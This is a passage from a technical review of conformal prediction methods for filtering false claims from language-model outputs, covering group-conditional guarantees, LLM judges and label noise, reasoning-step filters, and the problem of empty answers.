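| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |

If a developer has ten groups with 20 calibration examples each, there is a 51% chance that at least one group's coverage is below 80%. The 90% guarantee is still valid for all ten groups because it averages over calibration sets.

Adding enough features brings back the impossibility result. Once there are as many independent features as examples, the regression can pass through every score, including any value the developer guesses for the new one, so the method returns every answer. Gibbs and colleagues handle very flexible classes by adding a penalty to the regression, which leaves a gap between actual coverage and 1−α that they can estimate. This version takes a lot of computation, but Liu and colleagues report a 40-fold speed-up and prediction intervals that are 30% shorter. When the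 input has very many dimensions, they first compress it, so their guarantee applies to inputs with similar compressed representations.

### A filter threshold that depends on the prompt

Cherian and colleagues applied the method to factuality filtering. Each calibration response has its own threshold, and they fit a quantile of these thresholds as a function of features of the prompt and response, instead of using one quantile for all prompts. The regression includes the new example.

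The theorem bounds the probability that the loss of the filtered output exceeds a chosen limit, for every group or other weighting in the class. This probability is an average over calibration sets and new prompts, with the model, scorer, features, loss, limit and α held fixed. The labels on the claims determine which claims count as correct.

To test this, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from before 2024, to write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model then labelled the claims using passages from Wikipedia. The scorer was so poor at separating true from false claims that they allowed up to three false claims per biography. When they tried to guarantee no false claims while keeping most of the text, they could rarely do so with a probability above 50%.

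The features were the number of page views, its square and its cube. Over 200 trials with 5,890 calibration and 2,500 test biographies, the new filter met its target about equally often for famous and obscure people, while the original filter's success rate varied with popularity. The theorem covers weightings built from these three features and a constant. It does not cover the popularity bands in the published chart, so the even results across bands are an experimental finding. The features also let the method share information between bands. People with fewer than 100 views made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 88 calibration examples.

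Equal reliability made the answers unequal in length, because the filter retained more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. Noh and colleagues' filter has the same effect, retaining 51% of the claims about the most viewed people and 36% of those about the least viewed at an 80% target. People with unusual questions therefore receive less information, though no longer more errors.

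### A stated probability that varies with the prompt

Another way to deal with a difficult prompt is to keep the text and state a lower probability. Cherian and colleagues replace the fixed α with a function α(X), so that each reply comes with its own stated probability, 1−α(X). In the regression, each example's pinball loss uses its own α(Xᵢ). The theorem becomes

E[f(X) × (1{the output meets the limit} − (1−α(X)))] = 0 for every f in F.

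With only a constant f, this guarantee is very weak. Suppose the system labels half of its replies 90% and half 50%, but every reply has a 70% chance of being free of errors. The labels also average 70%, so the guarantee holds, but they carry no information about which replies are more reliable. In a simulation that used only a constant f, Cherian and colleagues found that actual coverage was unrelated to the stated level.

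They solve this by adding a feature for each combination of a group and an interval of stated probabilities. Then, for every group G and interval I,

P(the output meets the limit, given a stated probability in I and a prompt in G) = the average stated probability for such prompts.

For example, among medication questions with labels between 60% and 65%, between 60% and 65% of the replies will contain no false claim. Forecasters call such probabilities calibrated, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

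Multicalibration, a closely related notion from computer science, requires predicted probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups. It applies to the predictor obtained from one particular calibration set, while the guarantee here also averages over calibration sets. A deployed system with this guarantee could therefore give a probability of 63% for a group whose true rate is 58%, and no one could tell from a single deployment whether this was bad luck.

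The developer chooses α(X) using separate data. In the medical experiment, Cherian and colleagues aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each reply. For each prompt in part of the separate data, they found the lowest α at and above which the filter met this goal. They then fitted the 85% quantile of these values as a function of the features, so that most prompts would meet the goal, and restricted the result to between 0.1 and 0.5.

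The stated probability therefore could not fall below 50%, whatever the prompt. If keeping 70% of a reply would have required a lower probability, the filter deleted more text. The theorem covers the stated probability but does not guarantee how much of the reply the filter keeps.

### Learning the scorer through the procedure

A better scorer allows the filter to keep more text at the same stated probability. Conditional boosting, the third idea of Cherian and colleagues, learns one as a weighted sum of four existing ratings of a claim:

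- how often five further responses support it
- the probability of being correct that the model states when asked
- its position in the response
- the probability that the model assigns to the token for "true" when asked to judge it

Cherian and colleagues look for the weights that retain the most claims on held-out prompts after calibration. This is difficult because changing the weights changes every calibration score, which moves the threshold and affects which claims survive. They use a property of quantile regression to differentiate the threshold with respect to the weights. With d features, the fitted function passes exactly through the scores of d calibration examples, and a small change in the weights normally doesn't change which examples these are. The threshold for a new prompt is a fixed linear combination of those d scores, so its derivative is the same combination of their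 derivatives. Gradient descent can then improve the weights, using a smooth approximation to the count of retained claims.

An earlier method learned scores through split conformal prediction, which uses a single threshold for all inputs. This approach can improve the average by doing worse on difficult cases. In a synthetic test where outcomes varied much more for some inputs than others, it sometimes gave shorter intervals, but coverage was extremely poor for the most variable inputs. Learning scores through the conditional procedure kept coverage close to the target across all inputs.

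### What the medical experiment found

The medical data came from MedLFQA, which combines four collections of health questions with reference answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by whether the reference answer supported it. Language models had written some of the reference answers. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 questions to learn the scorer and the levels. They randomly split the rest into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

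At a fixed level of 90%, the filter retained 39% of the claims on average with the learned scorer, compared with 24% when it used only agreement between repeated responses. This is a large improvement, but the filter still deleted most of the claims. With variable levels, it retained at least 70% of the claims in most replies and stated probabilities between 50% and 85%. These probabilities closely matched the observed rates when the researchers grouped them into bands of five percentage points.

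One question was how often people need a shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5-Turbo replied that doctors typically recommend it once in a lifetime for adults aged 50 and over, in two doses two to six months apart. At a fixed level of 90%, the original filter deleted nearly the whole reply. The new method kept almost all of it, with a stated level of 63%.

The second version is more informative, but a patient may still be unable to act on it. The 63% figure means that more than a third of similar replies with similar labels contain at least one claim that the reference does not support. It doesn't indicate whether the doubtful claim is the age, the interval or the number of doses. If acting on a correct reply brings a benefit b and acting on a faulty one does harm c, then at 63% acting is worthwhile only if c is less than 1.7 times b (0.63/0.37). At 90%, c can be up to nine times b. A figure of 63% may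 be good enough for deciding what to ask a pharmacist, but not for deciding whether to take a drug.

### Multiplying the scores within each group

Noh and colleagues argue that a variable error level is unsuitable for medicine and law, where users need a fixed one. Their method, Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference, keeps α fixed and calibrates each group separately. It also changes the rule for where the filter stops. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the method combines their estimates. It then ranks the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities as it goes down the list.

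For example, four claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80 give running products of 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. If the estimates were exact and errors were independent across claims, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. Neither condition holds exactly, so the method sets the threshold by calibration.

The theorem bounds the probability that a filtered reply in a given group contains a false claim, as judged by the dataset's labels. This probability is an average over calibration sets and new prompts in that group, with the models, combined scorer, groups and α held fixed. Each reply belongs to exactly one group, so a single calibration can give a separate guarantee for each medical topic or for each difficulty level, but not for both as overlapping groups.

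The table gives the average share of claims retained over 30 trials, with the method of Cherian and colleagues held at a fixed level:

| Data and target | Original filter | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical questions, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical questions, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
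| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

They also let the method of Cherian and colleagues vary its level on the biographies, aiming to keep the same share of claims as their own method does at the 90% level. It kept 26% of the claims and 72% of its outputs had no errors, compared with 28% and 90% for their own method.

With an 80% target, the method of Cherian and colleagues reached 76%, 84% and 85% on three types of medical question, while the new method stayed within a point of 80%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of group calibration, because the new method also uses a different scorer and combines the scores differently. Noh and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of a linear threshold function, but a linear class can include an indicator for any group, and the earlier theorem then guarantees the target for that group. The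 earlier method's results were probably uneven because its features left out the relevant groups.

On a third dataset, ExpertQA, the original filter averaged 91% and the method of Cherian and colleagues 85% against a 95% target, even though both baselines have a marginal guarantee. Such shortfalls should not occur if the trials used random splits. A likely explanation is that many claims tied at the highest score and the filters kept claims scoring exactly at the threshold, so the retention figures for that dataset are not a fair comparison.

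### Conditional sets of sampled answers

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the regression to sets of whole answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control, samples several answers, has a verifier rate each one, and keeps those that pass a threshold fitted to features of the prompt. It calibrates the threshold on the rating of the best-rated correct answer to each prompt.

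The first theorem bounds the probability that the set contains no correct answer, for every non-negative weighting in the chosen class. This probability is an average over calibration sets, new prompts and sampled answers, with the model, verifier, features, number of draws and α held fixed. An answer counts as correct if it passes a correctness rule. As stated, the theorem allows any α, but no threshold can put a correct answer in the set if the model never drew one. The proof equates success with the best correct answer passing the threshold, which is invalid when none of the drawn answers is correct. In their synthetic tests, Ye and colleagues give prompts with no correct draws the worst possible rating, so a sufficiently loose threshold would count them as successes. They avoid this error in the reported results by checking the actual labels.

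The second theorem lowers the error target slightly to give a calibration-conditional guarantee. Although its title refers to conditional coverage, it bounds the error averaged over all prompts and gives no separate guarantee for groups. It also needs a confidence level. The synthetic tests set δ = 0.90, so the guarantee has to hold for only 10% of calibration sets. The correction is proportional to √ln(1/δ), so it would be about five times as large at the more usual δ = 0.05.

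The experiments nevertheless show a clear benefit for difficult prompts. On synthetic data with a 90% target, coverage in the worst-covered of ten difficulty groups was 57% with a single threshold and 89% with a conditional threshold. Fitting a threshold to difficulty without the conformal correction gave 84%, so most of the improvement came from adapting the threshold to difficulty.

Llama-3-8B generated five answers to each arithmetic problem in GSM8K. Compared with a single threshold, the conditional method with a 90% target raised coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups from 56% to 86% and reduced the average set from 4.4 answers to 1.5. But the verifier's top-ranked answer alone was correct on 87% of problems in the worst group and 96% overall. The single threshold was therefore a weak baseline, and a developer would have had little reason to use the conditional sets here.

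The shorter version of the method keeps answers in the order they were sampled and drops any after the best-rated one. On TriviaQA, it reached 76% coverage against a target of 80%. Dropping answers can remove the correct one, which the first theorem does not account for. The full set with the second theorem's correction reached 80% overall. In the worse of two groups it reached 76%, compared with 65% for a single threshold.

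Coverage depended as much on the choice of features as on the method. With a 70% target, the same full-set version covered 53% of prompts in the worse group when the feature was how much the sampled answers varied, and 57% when it was the verifier's worst rating. It covered 69% with a feature that marked the hard group directly. Ye and colleagues call this the best feature map they found, so the 69% probably overstates what a developer could expect from features chosen in advance.

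### What each guarantee conditions on

The word "conditional" covers several different guarantees in this literature, including Azizi's.

| Guarantee | Prompts for which it holds | Treatment of the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and colleagues | Every non-negative weighting in the class, including overlapping groups | Averages over it |
| Cherian and colleagues, variable level | Each chosen combination of group and stated probability | Averages over it |
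| Noh and colleagues | Each of several groups that do not overlap | Averages over it |
| Ye and colleagues, first theorem | Every non-negative weighting in the class | Averages over it |
| Ye and colleagues, second theorem | All prompts together | Holds for at least a share 1−δ of calibration sets |
| Azizi | Questions whose reference answer is among the draws | Averages over it, but fixes the data used to choose the scoring rule |

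None of these guarantees holds for each group given the particular calibration set a developer has. Christopher Jung and colleagues proved such a result in 2023 for ordinary quantile regression, and it allows overlapping groups. However, Gibbs and colleagues report that its error bound shrinks only as (d ln n/n)^(1/4). With 10 groups (d) and 1,000 examples (n), this is about 0.5 before accounting for constants and group sizes, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at that scale.

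For groups that do not overlap, a developer can calibrate each group separately, using the stricter threshold that Vovk's analysis gives for a single calibration set. For 90% confidence that all ten of ten groups reach 90% coverage, each group's probability of missing that coverage can be at most 1%. With 100 examples per group, the threshold must then be the 97th smallest score instead of the 91st, which allows three calibration errors per group instead of nine. The procedure takes 1,000 labelled examples in total.

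## Who decides that a claim is correct: annotators, judges and dependent claims

Labelling 1,000 responses claim by claim is slow and expensive, so many developers leave it to another language model, known as a judge. The theorems still hold, because their proofs use only the ranking of the calibration examples, whatever the labels mean. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their guarantee holds for any definition of a correct claim, whether experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker do the labelling. But the guarantee then bounds the probability that a filtered reply contains a claim the labeller would mark as false. A conclusion about truth also needs a premise about how often the labeller is wrong, and in which direction.

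### Labelling rules move the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling because they had found extensive errors in earlier work that relied on crowd workers. They checked claims with Google and labelled each one factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They counted factual and subjective claims as correct and the rest as incorrect. They finished labelling before running the experiments, so the results could not influence the labels.

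These rules affect what "80% factual" means. They make the filter more lenient by accepting opinions, so a biography can call an actor "beloved" without that counting as an error. They also make it stricter by counting a true detail about an obscure person as an error if no source confirms it.

A single label can greatly change how many claims the filter keeps when the calibration set is small. In the earlier example of nine invented responses, the filter kept only one of the 27 claims at α = 0.1 because of one confident false claim. If the annotator had labelled that claim an opinion, the filter would have kept 13.

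The share of true claims in a response also depends on how the response is split into claims. Suppose a reply has two sentences, one with a single correct detail and the other with two correct details and a wrong date. Half of its claims are true if each sentence counts as a claim, but three quarters are true if each detail does. If the developer requires at least 70% of the claims to be true, the reply fails under the first split and passes under the second. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that there is no agreed way to split text, and that a guarantee about the share of true claims is meaningless without one.

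Splitting can also create errors. "This drug is safe unless you take lithium" may be true, but a poor splitter could reduce it to "This drug is safe". In their 2026 study of the filter, Chen and colleagues told the splitting model to make every claim self-contained and avoid pronouns. Such instructions reduce the problem, but the theorem assumes a fixed splitter and does not guarantee its quality.

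### The bound for an imperfect judge

With a model as judge, the factuality theorem bounds the probability that the judge would reject at least one claim in the filtered reply. A claim counts as correct if the judge accepts it, given its instructions and reference text. The probability averages over calibration sets, new prompts and any randomness in the judge's verdicts, with the language model, splitter, scorer, judge, α and n held fixed.

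A reply with a false claim either gets rejected by the judge or passes. Hence

P(the reply contains a false claim) = P(it does, and the judge rejects it) + P(it does, and the judge passes it).

The judge rejects at most a share α of all replies, so the true error rate is at most α plus the probability that the judge passes a reply containing a falsehood.

Suppose α = 10% and the judge would reject 100 of 1,000 filtered replies. Of those 100, 80 contain a false claim and 20 are sound. Among the 900 that pass, 60 contain a false claim that the judge misses. The bound is 10% + 6% = 16%, while the true error rate is (80 + 60)/1,000 = 14%. The bound is higher because it counts the 20 sound replies that the judge rejected as errors.

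The 6% in this calculation is a share of all replies. The judge missed 43% of the 140 faulty replies. A developer who has measured a judge's miss rate on faulty replies can't add it to α. If the judge misses a share m of faulty replies, the true error rate is at most α/(1−m). For α = 10% and m = 43%, this bound is 17.5%, slightly looser than the 16% above.

### A filter can leave the judge with the hardest errors

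Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on unfiltered claims, but the guarantee depends on its accuracy on claims that survive the filter. The filter has already removed the false claims that the scorer rated low. If the judge tends to accept the same false claims that the scorer rates highly, it will miss a larger share of the false claims that remain than of false claims in general.

For example, suppose that 80 of 100 false claims are obvious errors and the other 20 are popular myths. The judge misses 5% of the obvious errors and 60% of the myths. The filter deletes 95% of the obvious errors and 25% of the myths. We assume that the judge's mistakes and the filter's mistakes are independent within each kind of claim.

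| | Obvious errors | Popular myths | All false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed by the judge | 4 | 12 | 16 (16%) |
| After filtering | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Missed by the judge | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 (48%) |

The judge's miss rate triples although the judge has not changed. This can happen even when the scorer and judge are different models, because two models trained on similar text may have learned the same false claims. A judge given a reliable reference should share fewer of the scorer's errors.

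The source of the reference therefore matters. Chen and colleagues used one small model, gpt-5-nano, to split responses into claims, label the claims and merge those that the filter kept. In many of their experiments, it also wrote the responses. For biographies, it labeled claims by comparing them with the person's Wikipedia page. For mathematics problems, it had also written the reference material, so the same mathematical error could appear in the response, the reference and the label.

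### Conservative noise and harmful noise

Judges can also err by rejecting true claims, which makes the filter stricter than necessary. Let t be the share of faulty replies that the judge rejects, f the share of sound replies that it rejects, and e the true error rate. The judge's rejection rate is then te + f(1−e). If that rate is exactly 10%, the true error rate depends on the judge as follows:

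| Judge | Faulty replies rejected (t) | Sound replies rejected (f) | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Reverses 5% of its verdicts at random | 95% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Misses errors and raises false alarms | 70% | 5% | 7.7% |
| Only misses errors | 70% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Only misses errors, more often | 50% | 0% | 20% |

Label noise is conservative when the judge wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly accepts. If 10% of replies are faulty, there are nine sound replies for every faulty one, so a low rate of wrong rejections can offset a much higher rate of wrong acceptances. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of faulty replies makes equal numbers of both mistakes if it rejects 3.3% of sound ones.

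When a judge wrongly marks some true claims as false, the filter may have to remove many true claims to meet its target. Suppose that every response has ten true claims, and the judge marks each as false with a 5% chance, regardless of its score. The chance that the judge marks both of two retained claims as true is 0.95², or about 90%. If the filter may retain a claim marked false in at most 10% of responses, it can keep only about two of the ten claims.

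Research on label noise in classification finds the same two effects. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator and checked whether its prediction sets contained the label chosen by the majority of about 50 annotators. The single annotator disagreed with the majority on about 5% of images. Coverage rose from the intended 90% to about 93%, and the sets became larger. Wrong labels tend to have high scores because the model assigns them low probability, so they raise the threshold.

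In a simulation with ten classes, flipping 5% of the labels at random had a similar effect. But coverage fell below the target when the noise turned the rarest classes into the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that this can happen in medicine, when annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. A lenient fact-checking judge makes the same kind of mistake, because it marks a few false claims as true among many true ones.

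They also prove that for any noise that changes the labels, some score function gives worse coverage than it would with clean labels. The claim in their title therefore holds for common kinds of noise but not for all noise. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) bounds both over-coverage and under-coverage without assumptions about the noise.

If noise changes no event's probability by more than ε, a developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating at α−ε. Einbinder and colleagues give a correction of this type, although their printed formula adds it to α instead of subtracting it, and they warn that ε is hard to estimate. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) instead model how the labels go wrong and use that model to estimate the threshold that clean labels would have given. This could help with a judge that errs at a known, steady rate, but it would not correct for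 shared blind spots if the error model leaves out how convincing a claim is.

### Agreement with people

Chen and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 randomly sampled claims from biographies. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the two students agreed with each other on 73.0%. They conclude that the judge performs on a par with individual annotators, which is fair, since with 200 claims each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points.

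This is less reassuring for a certificate, because the students disagreed on 27% of the claims, and a reply that meets a 95% target by one student's labels might fail it by the other's. The agreement rates also don't show whether the judge's errors were mostly misses or false alarms. Because the sample was random, it doesn't show how the judge performs on claims that survive filtering.

*FACTUM* (2026), a study of invented citations, reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On 100 judgments, the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had an average kappa of 0.68 with the human assessors, compared with 0.71 between the assessors themselves. The judge's labels varied by less than 1.5% across several temperatures, which shows that they are repeatable but not that they are correct.

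Newer judges may agree with people more often, but cost limits their use. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge's instructions on 540 outputs that the researchers had labelled for faithfulness to a source, then checked the instructions on another 108. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the researchers' labels on both samples, but it was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used Kimi. In a separate rating of fluency, Kimi and DeepSeek were both stricter than the human annotators, by an amount that varied by language. A judge could therefore be conservative in one language and lenient in another.

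*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) explicitly states its statistical guarantee in terms of agreement with people and cautions that the guarantee does not certify absolute correctness. This caveat applies whenever the labels come from human preferences.

### A few human labels and many automatic ones

A developer can avoid trusting the judge by having people label a random sample of the same outputs. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the risk as

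average loss by the judge on the large set + (average loss by people − average loss by the judge) on the small set.

The term in brackets corrects the judge's bias. Suppose the judge finds errors in 6% of 10,000 replies. On another 200 replies, people find errors in 9% and the judge finds them in 5%. The corrected estimate is 6% + 9% − 5% = 10%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a good judge makes it more precise. If the judge disagrees with people on 4% of the replies in this example, and every disagreement is a miss, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. With human labels alone it would be 2.0, so using the judge improves precision about as much as adding 200 human labels.

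Einbinder and colleagues turn the estimate into an upper confidence bound and use it to choose a threshold. The guarantee bounds the risk on new prompts, as measured by human labels, with the model, loss and judge fixed. It holds for at least a fraction 1−δ of labelled and unlabelled calibration sets. They tested the method on image classification and on stopping a language model early, but not on factuality filtering.

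Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, instead measure the judge's error rates and use them to decide whether to certify a system:

1. People and the judge both label a small set of outputs, which gives estimates of t and f.
2. The tolerated error rate α becomes a rejection rate for the judge, f + (t−f)α.
3. A safety margin lowers this rate to allow for sampling error in the large judged set and in the estimates of t and f.
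4. The system passes if the judge rejects a smaller share of the large set.

Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the judge has assessed 10,000 replies. People label 200 others and find 10 faulty, and the judge rejects nine of those and four of the 190 sound ones. Step 2 then gives a threshold of 10.9% on the judge's rejection rate. The safety margin lowers it to 8.6%, which corresponds to a true error rate of about 7.4%. With a binomial test on the 200 human labels alone, a system could pass with at most 12 errors, or 6%. Using the judge therefore allows somewhat worse systems to pass at the same nominal confidence.

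If a weaker judge rejects eight of the ten faulty replies and 19 of the sound ones, the limit falls to a true error rate of about 4.4%. The developer would then do better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge helps. Their test has less power than versions of the prediction-powered method, a tradeoff they accept because the test shows how the judge fails.

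If a system's true error rate is α or more, the test has at most a δ chance of certifying it. That chance is over draws of both sets, with the system and judge fixed and human verdicts taken as the truth. Feng and colleagues say this bound holds for finite samples, but the printed formula uses a normal approximation and estimated variances. With only ten faulty replies in the human-labelled set, that approximation could be poor.

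Both methods deal with shared blind spots if people label filtered replies, because the small sample then measures the judge on the errors that survive filtering. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests such conditions in simulations. People audit a random 5% to 15% of cases, and the inference stays valid even if the developer checks the results repeatedly and stops at any time. It remained valid when the judges were biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82, and when they all failed together on about 8% of cases. The random audits make the inference valid, so the judges affect only how many human labels the method needs.

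### When a true step loses its support

So far, we have treated each claim as true or false by itself, which works for a biography. But a step in a calculation may be true and still make no sense once the filter has removed an earlier step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* shows this with a problem about points on a straight line. GPT-4 wrote two expressions for the slope and set them equal, but later made an arithmetic mistake. The older filter removed the mistake and also one of the two expressions, so the next step, "Setting these equal", referred to an expression that was no longer there.

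The 2025 study, by Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, therefore changes the loss. A sequence of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the prompt and a body of accepted truths. The loss is 1 if any claim fails this test. The annotator decides what counts as deduced, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need an explanation for a schoolchild. The definition does not require relevance, so a sound argument about something else would pass.

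The filter needs to know which claims depend on which. GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to those that rely on it. The procedure is then:

1. Give each claim a risk score, which is low if it appears often in five alternative responses.
2. For each possible risk limit, keep the claims at or below the limit, then delete any claim that has lost a step it relies on, directly or indirectly.
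3. For each calibration response, find the lowest risk limit at which the remaining text is no longer coherently factual.
4. Choose one limit for new responses by split conformal prediction on these values.

The theorem bounds the probability that the filtered text is not coherently factual. The probability is an average over calibration sets and new prompts, with the model, splitter, graph-drawing method, scorer, α and n held fixed. Annotators judge correctness, and the bound holds even if the graphs are wrong, as long as they assess the filtered texts directly.

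That condition is demanding, so the researchers also tried labels that took less work. Annotators judged whether each claim would be true if the claims it relied on in the graph were true, and the rest of the verdict came from the graph. If GPT-4o leaves out an arrow, neither the filter nor the label will account for the missing step, because both depend on the graph.

For the MATH competition problems, the researchers reused the GPT-4 responses from the 2024 factuality study, calibrated on the cheaper labels and checked the results against direct human assessment. The measured rates stayed within the theoretical bounds. On FELM, a set of word problems with only the cheaper labels, the results were slightly off target, perhaps because of errors in the graphs.

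On MATH, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them when the level was 85%. The older filter missed the target for coherence because it was not calibrated for it. Deleting unsupported claims from the older filter's output made the text coherent, but often overshot the target and kept fewer claims at the same nominal level. A simple chain, in which every step relies on all earlier ones, also kept fewer claims at most levels.

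Coherent fragments were more useful for a second attempt. GPT made errors on 28% of the problems when it started from scratch. When it received a filtered solution to complete, the error rates were:

| α used for filtering | From coherent fragments | From the older filter's fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

Coherence did not make the filtered solutions more complete, though. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter.

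The graphs are the weakest part of the method. The researchers checked the first ten from GPT-4o by hand, and all ten met their requirements. With a sample that small, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Only four of ten graphs from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed, and GPT-4o did poorly on long solutions. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, since facts about a person's life mostly don't follow from one another.

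### Certifying the start of a solution

CROP, a simpler method from *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026), uses a scorer to rate the risk of each step and returns only the steps before the first one above a threshold. The beginning of a coherently factual argument is always coherently factual, so removing later steps cannot take away the support for an earlier one.

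The loss is 1 if the returned part contains a step labelled wrong in the dataset. Raising the threshold never shortens that part, so the loss is monotone and conformal risk control applies. The theorem bounds the probability that the returned part contains a labelled error, averaged over calibration sets and new solutions, with the scorer, labelling rules, α and n fixed. Depending on the dataset, the labels may come from people, programs or model judges, and Cheung and colleagues state the guarantee relative to those labels.

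One CROP example shows why the cut has to remove every step after a mistake. A boy has 90 cards, loses eight and buys 14, but the solution leaves out the loss and gives a total of 104. That step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156. The last four steps calculate a percentage from the wrong total but score at most 0.043, so a filter that applied the threshold to each step separately would keep them. CROP returns only the two correct steps before the mistake, and a second attempt from there reaches the right answer of 33%.

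Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a method that accepts or withholds the whole solution, both at α = 0.05. CROP kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems, and the other method kept 95.8%. On GSM8K word problems, CROP kept 81.6% and the other method 77.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap. Across six datasets, the scorer that best separated right steps from wrong ones did not always retain the longest certified beginnings. One false alarm on an early step can cause a long correct solution to be discarded, however well the scorer rates the other steps.

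### Correcting the reasoning during generation

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, try to repair errors as the model writes. Their system uses fixed rules, a neural network and consistency checks to test each statement against physical laws and the statements already accepted. If a statement fails, the system returns to the accepted text and generates a different continuation. The loss requires every statement to agree with established science and to follow from what came before.

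Mo and colleagues report that 91.7% of outputs were scientifically valid at α = 0.10. On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% correctly, so an output can pass the validity check without solving the problem. The accuracy gain over DeepSeek-R1, which reached 49.8%, is small. Mo and colleagues give GPT-4's score as both 45.8% and 43.5%, so the comparison with GPT-4 is uncertain.

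The guarantee depends more on the labels when a system regenerates claims than when it deletes them. The calibration examples have to go through the same cycle of checking and rewriting as new ones, or they will not be exchangeable. The system also keeps rewriting a statement until it passes the validators, so the surviving errors are those that the validators cannot detect. Mo and colleagues report a kappa above 0.7 between their automated test of deducibility and domain experts. A more relevant figure for the certificate would be how often experts find an error in text that the system has rewritten to pass.

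## Empty answers, abstention and the part played by the scorer

As with prediction sets, a factuality filter's guarantee holds even if the scorer is bad, but the scorer's quality determines how much useful text the filter keeps. The filter may keep nothing, and because the factuality theorem counts an empty output as correct, it can reach its target mostly by deleting whole answers.

### A filter with a random scorer

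Suppose every response contains eight true claims and two false ones, and the scorer gives each claim a random number between 0 and 1. For a target of 80% and a large calibration set, the threshold q must be just high enough that both false claims fall below it 80% of the time. So q² = 0.8, and q is about 0.894. Each claim, true or false, then has a 10.6% chance of being kept, and all ten are removed with probability q¹⁰, or 33%.

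| Target | True claims kept | Empty outputs | Outputs with a false claim | Non-empty outputs with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.6% | 33% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 59% | 10% | 24% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 95% | 1% | 20% |

The theorem holds in every row. Raising the target from 80% to 99% cuts the error rate by a factor of twenty over all outputs, but only by a third among non-empty outputs. No target can bring the last column below 20%, because at a very high threshold a non-empty output is almost always a single claim picked at random, and a fifth of all claims are false. A perfect scorer would keep all eight true claims and remove both false ones at every target.

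If a share v of the outputs is empty and a share α of all outputs contains an error, the error rate among the non-empty outputs is α/(1−v). For example, if half the outputs are empty and 10% of all outputs contain an error, then 20% of the non-empty ones contain an error. The patient who asks about ibuprofen and gets a reply always sees a non-empty output, so a developer who quotes a 90% guarantee should also state how often the filter removes everything.

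### Measures that penalise empty answers

In their 2026 study of the filter, Chen and colleagues propose four measures for this purpose:

- The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that retain at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty outputs without a false claim.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to recover the answer to the question.
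- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among responses that were sufficient before filtering.

If 80 of 100 responses contain the answer before filtering and 60 still do afterwards, sufficient correctness is 60% and conditional sufficient correctness is 75%. The model failed to give the answer in 20 responses and the filter removed it from another 20, but the 60% figure combines both kinds of failure.

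Chen and colleagues tested the filter on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system gives the model documents to read before it answers. They assumed perfect retrieval, so for a biography the model always received the person's Wikipedia page. Even so, at high factuality targets the filter kept few of the true claims, whichever scorer they used, and many outputs were empty or uninformative. Mohri and Hashimoto had reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Chen and colleagues tested targets up to 95%, which probably explains part of the difference.

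Before any filtering, access to the reference text raised sufficient correctness for every model family tested. On biographies of little-known people, Qwen3-4B with the Wikipedia page was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A filter can't add an answer that a response lacks, so a developer whose responses often lack one has more to gain from better documents than from a better threshold.

### Small scorers against large ones

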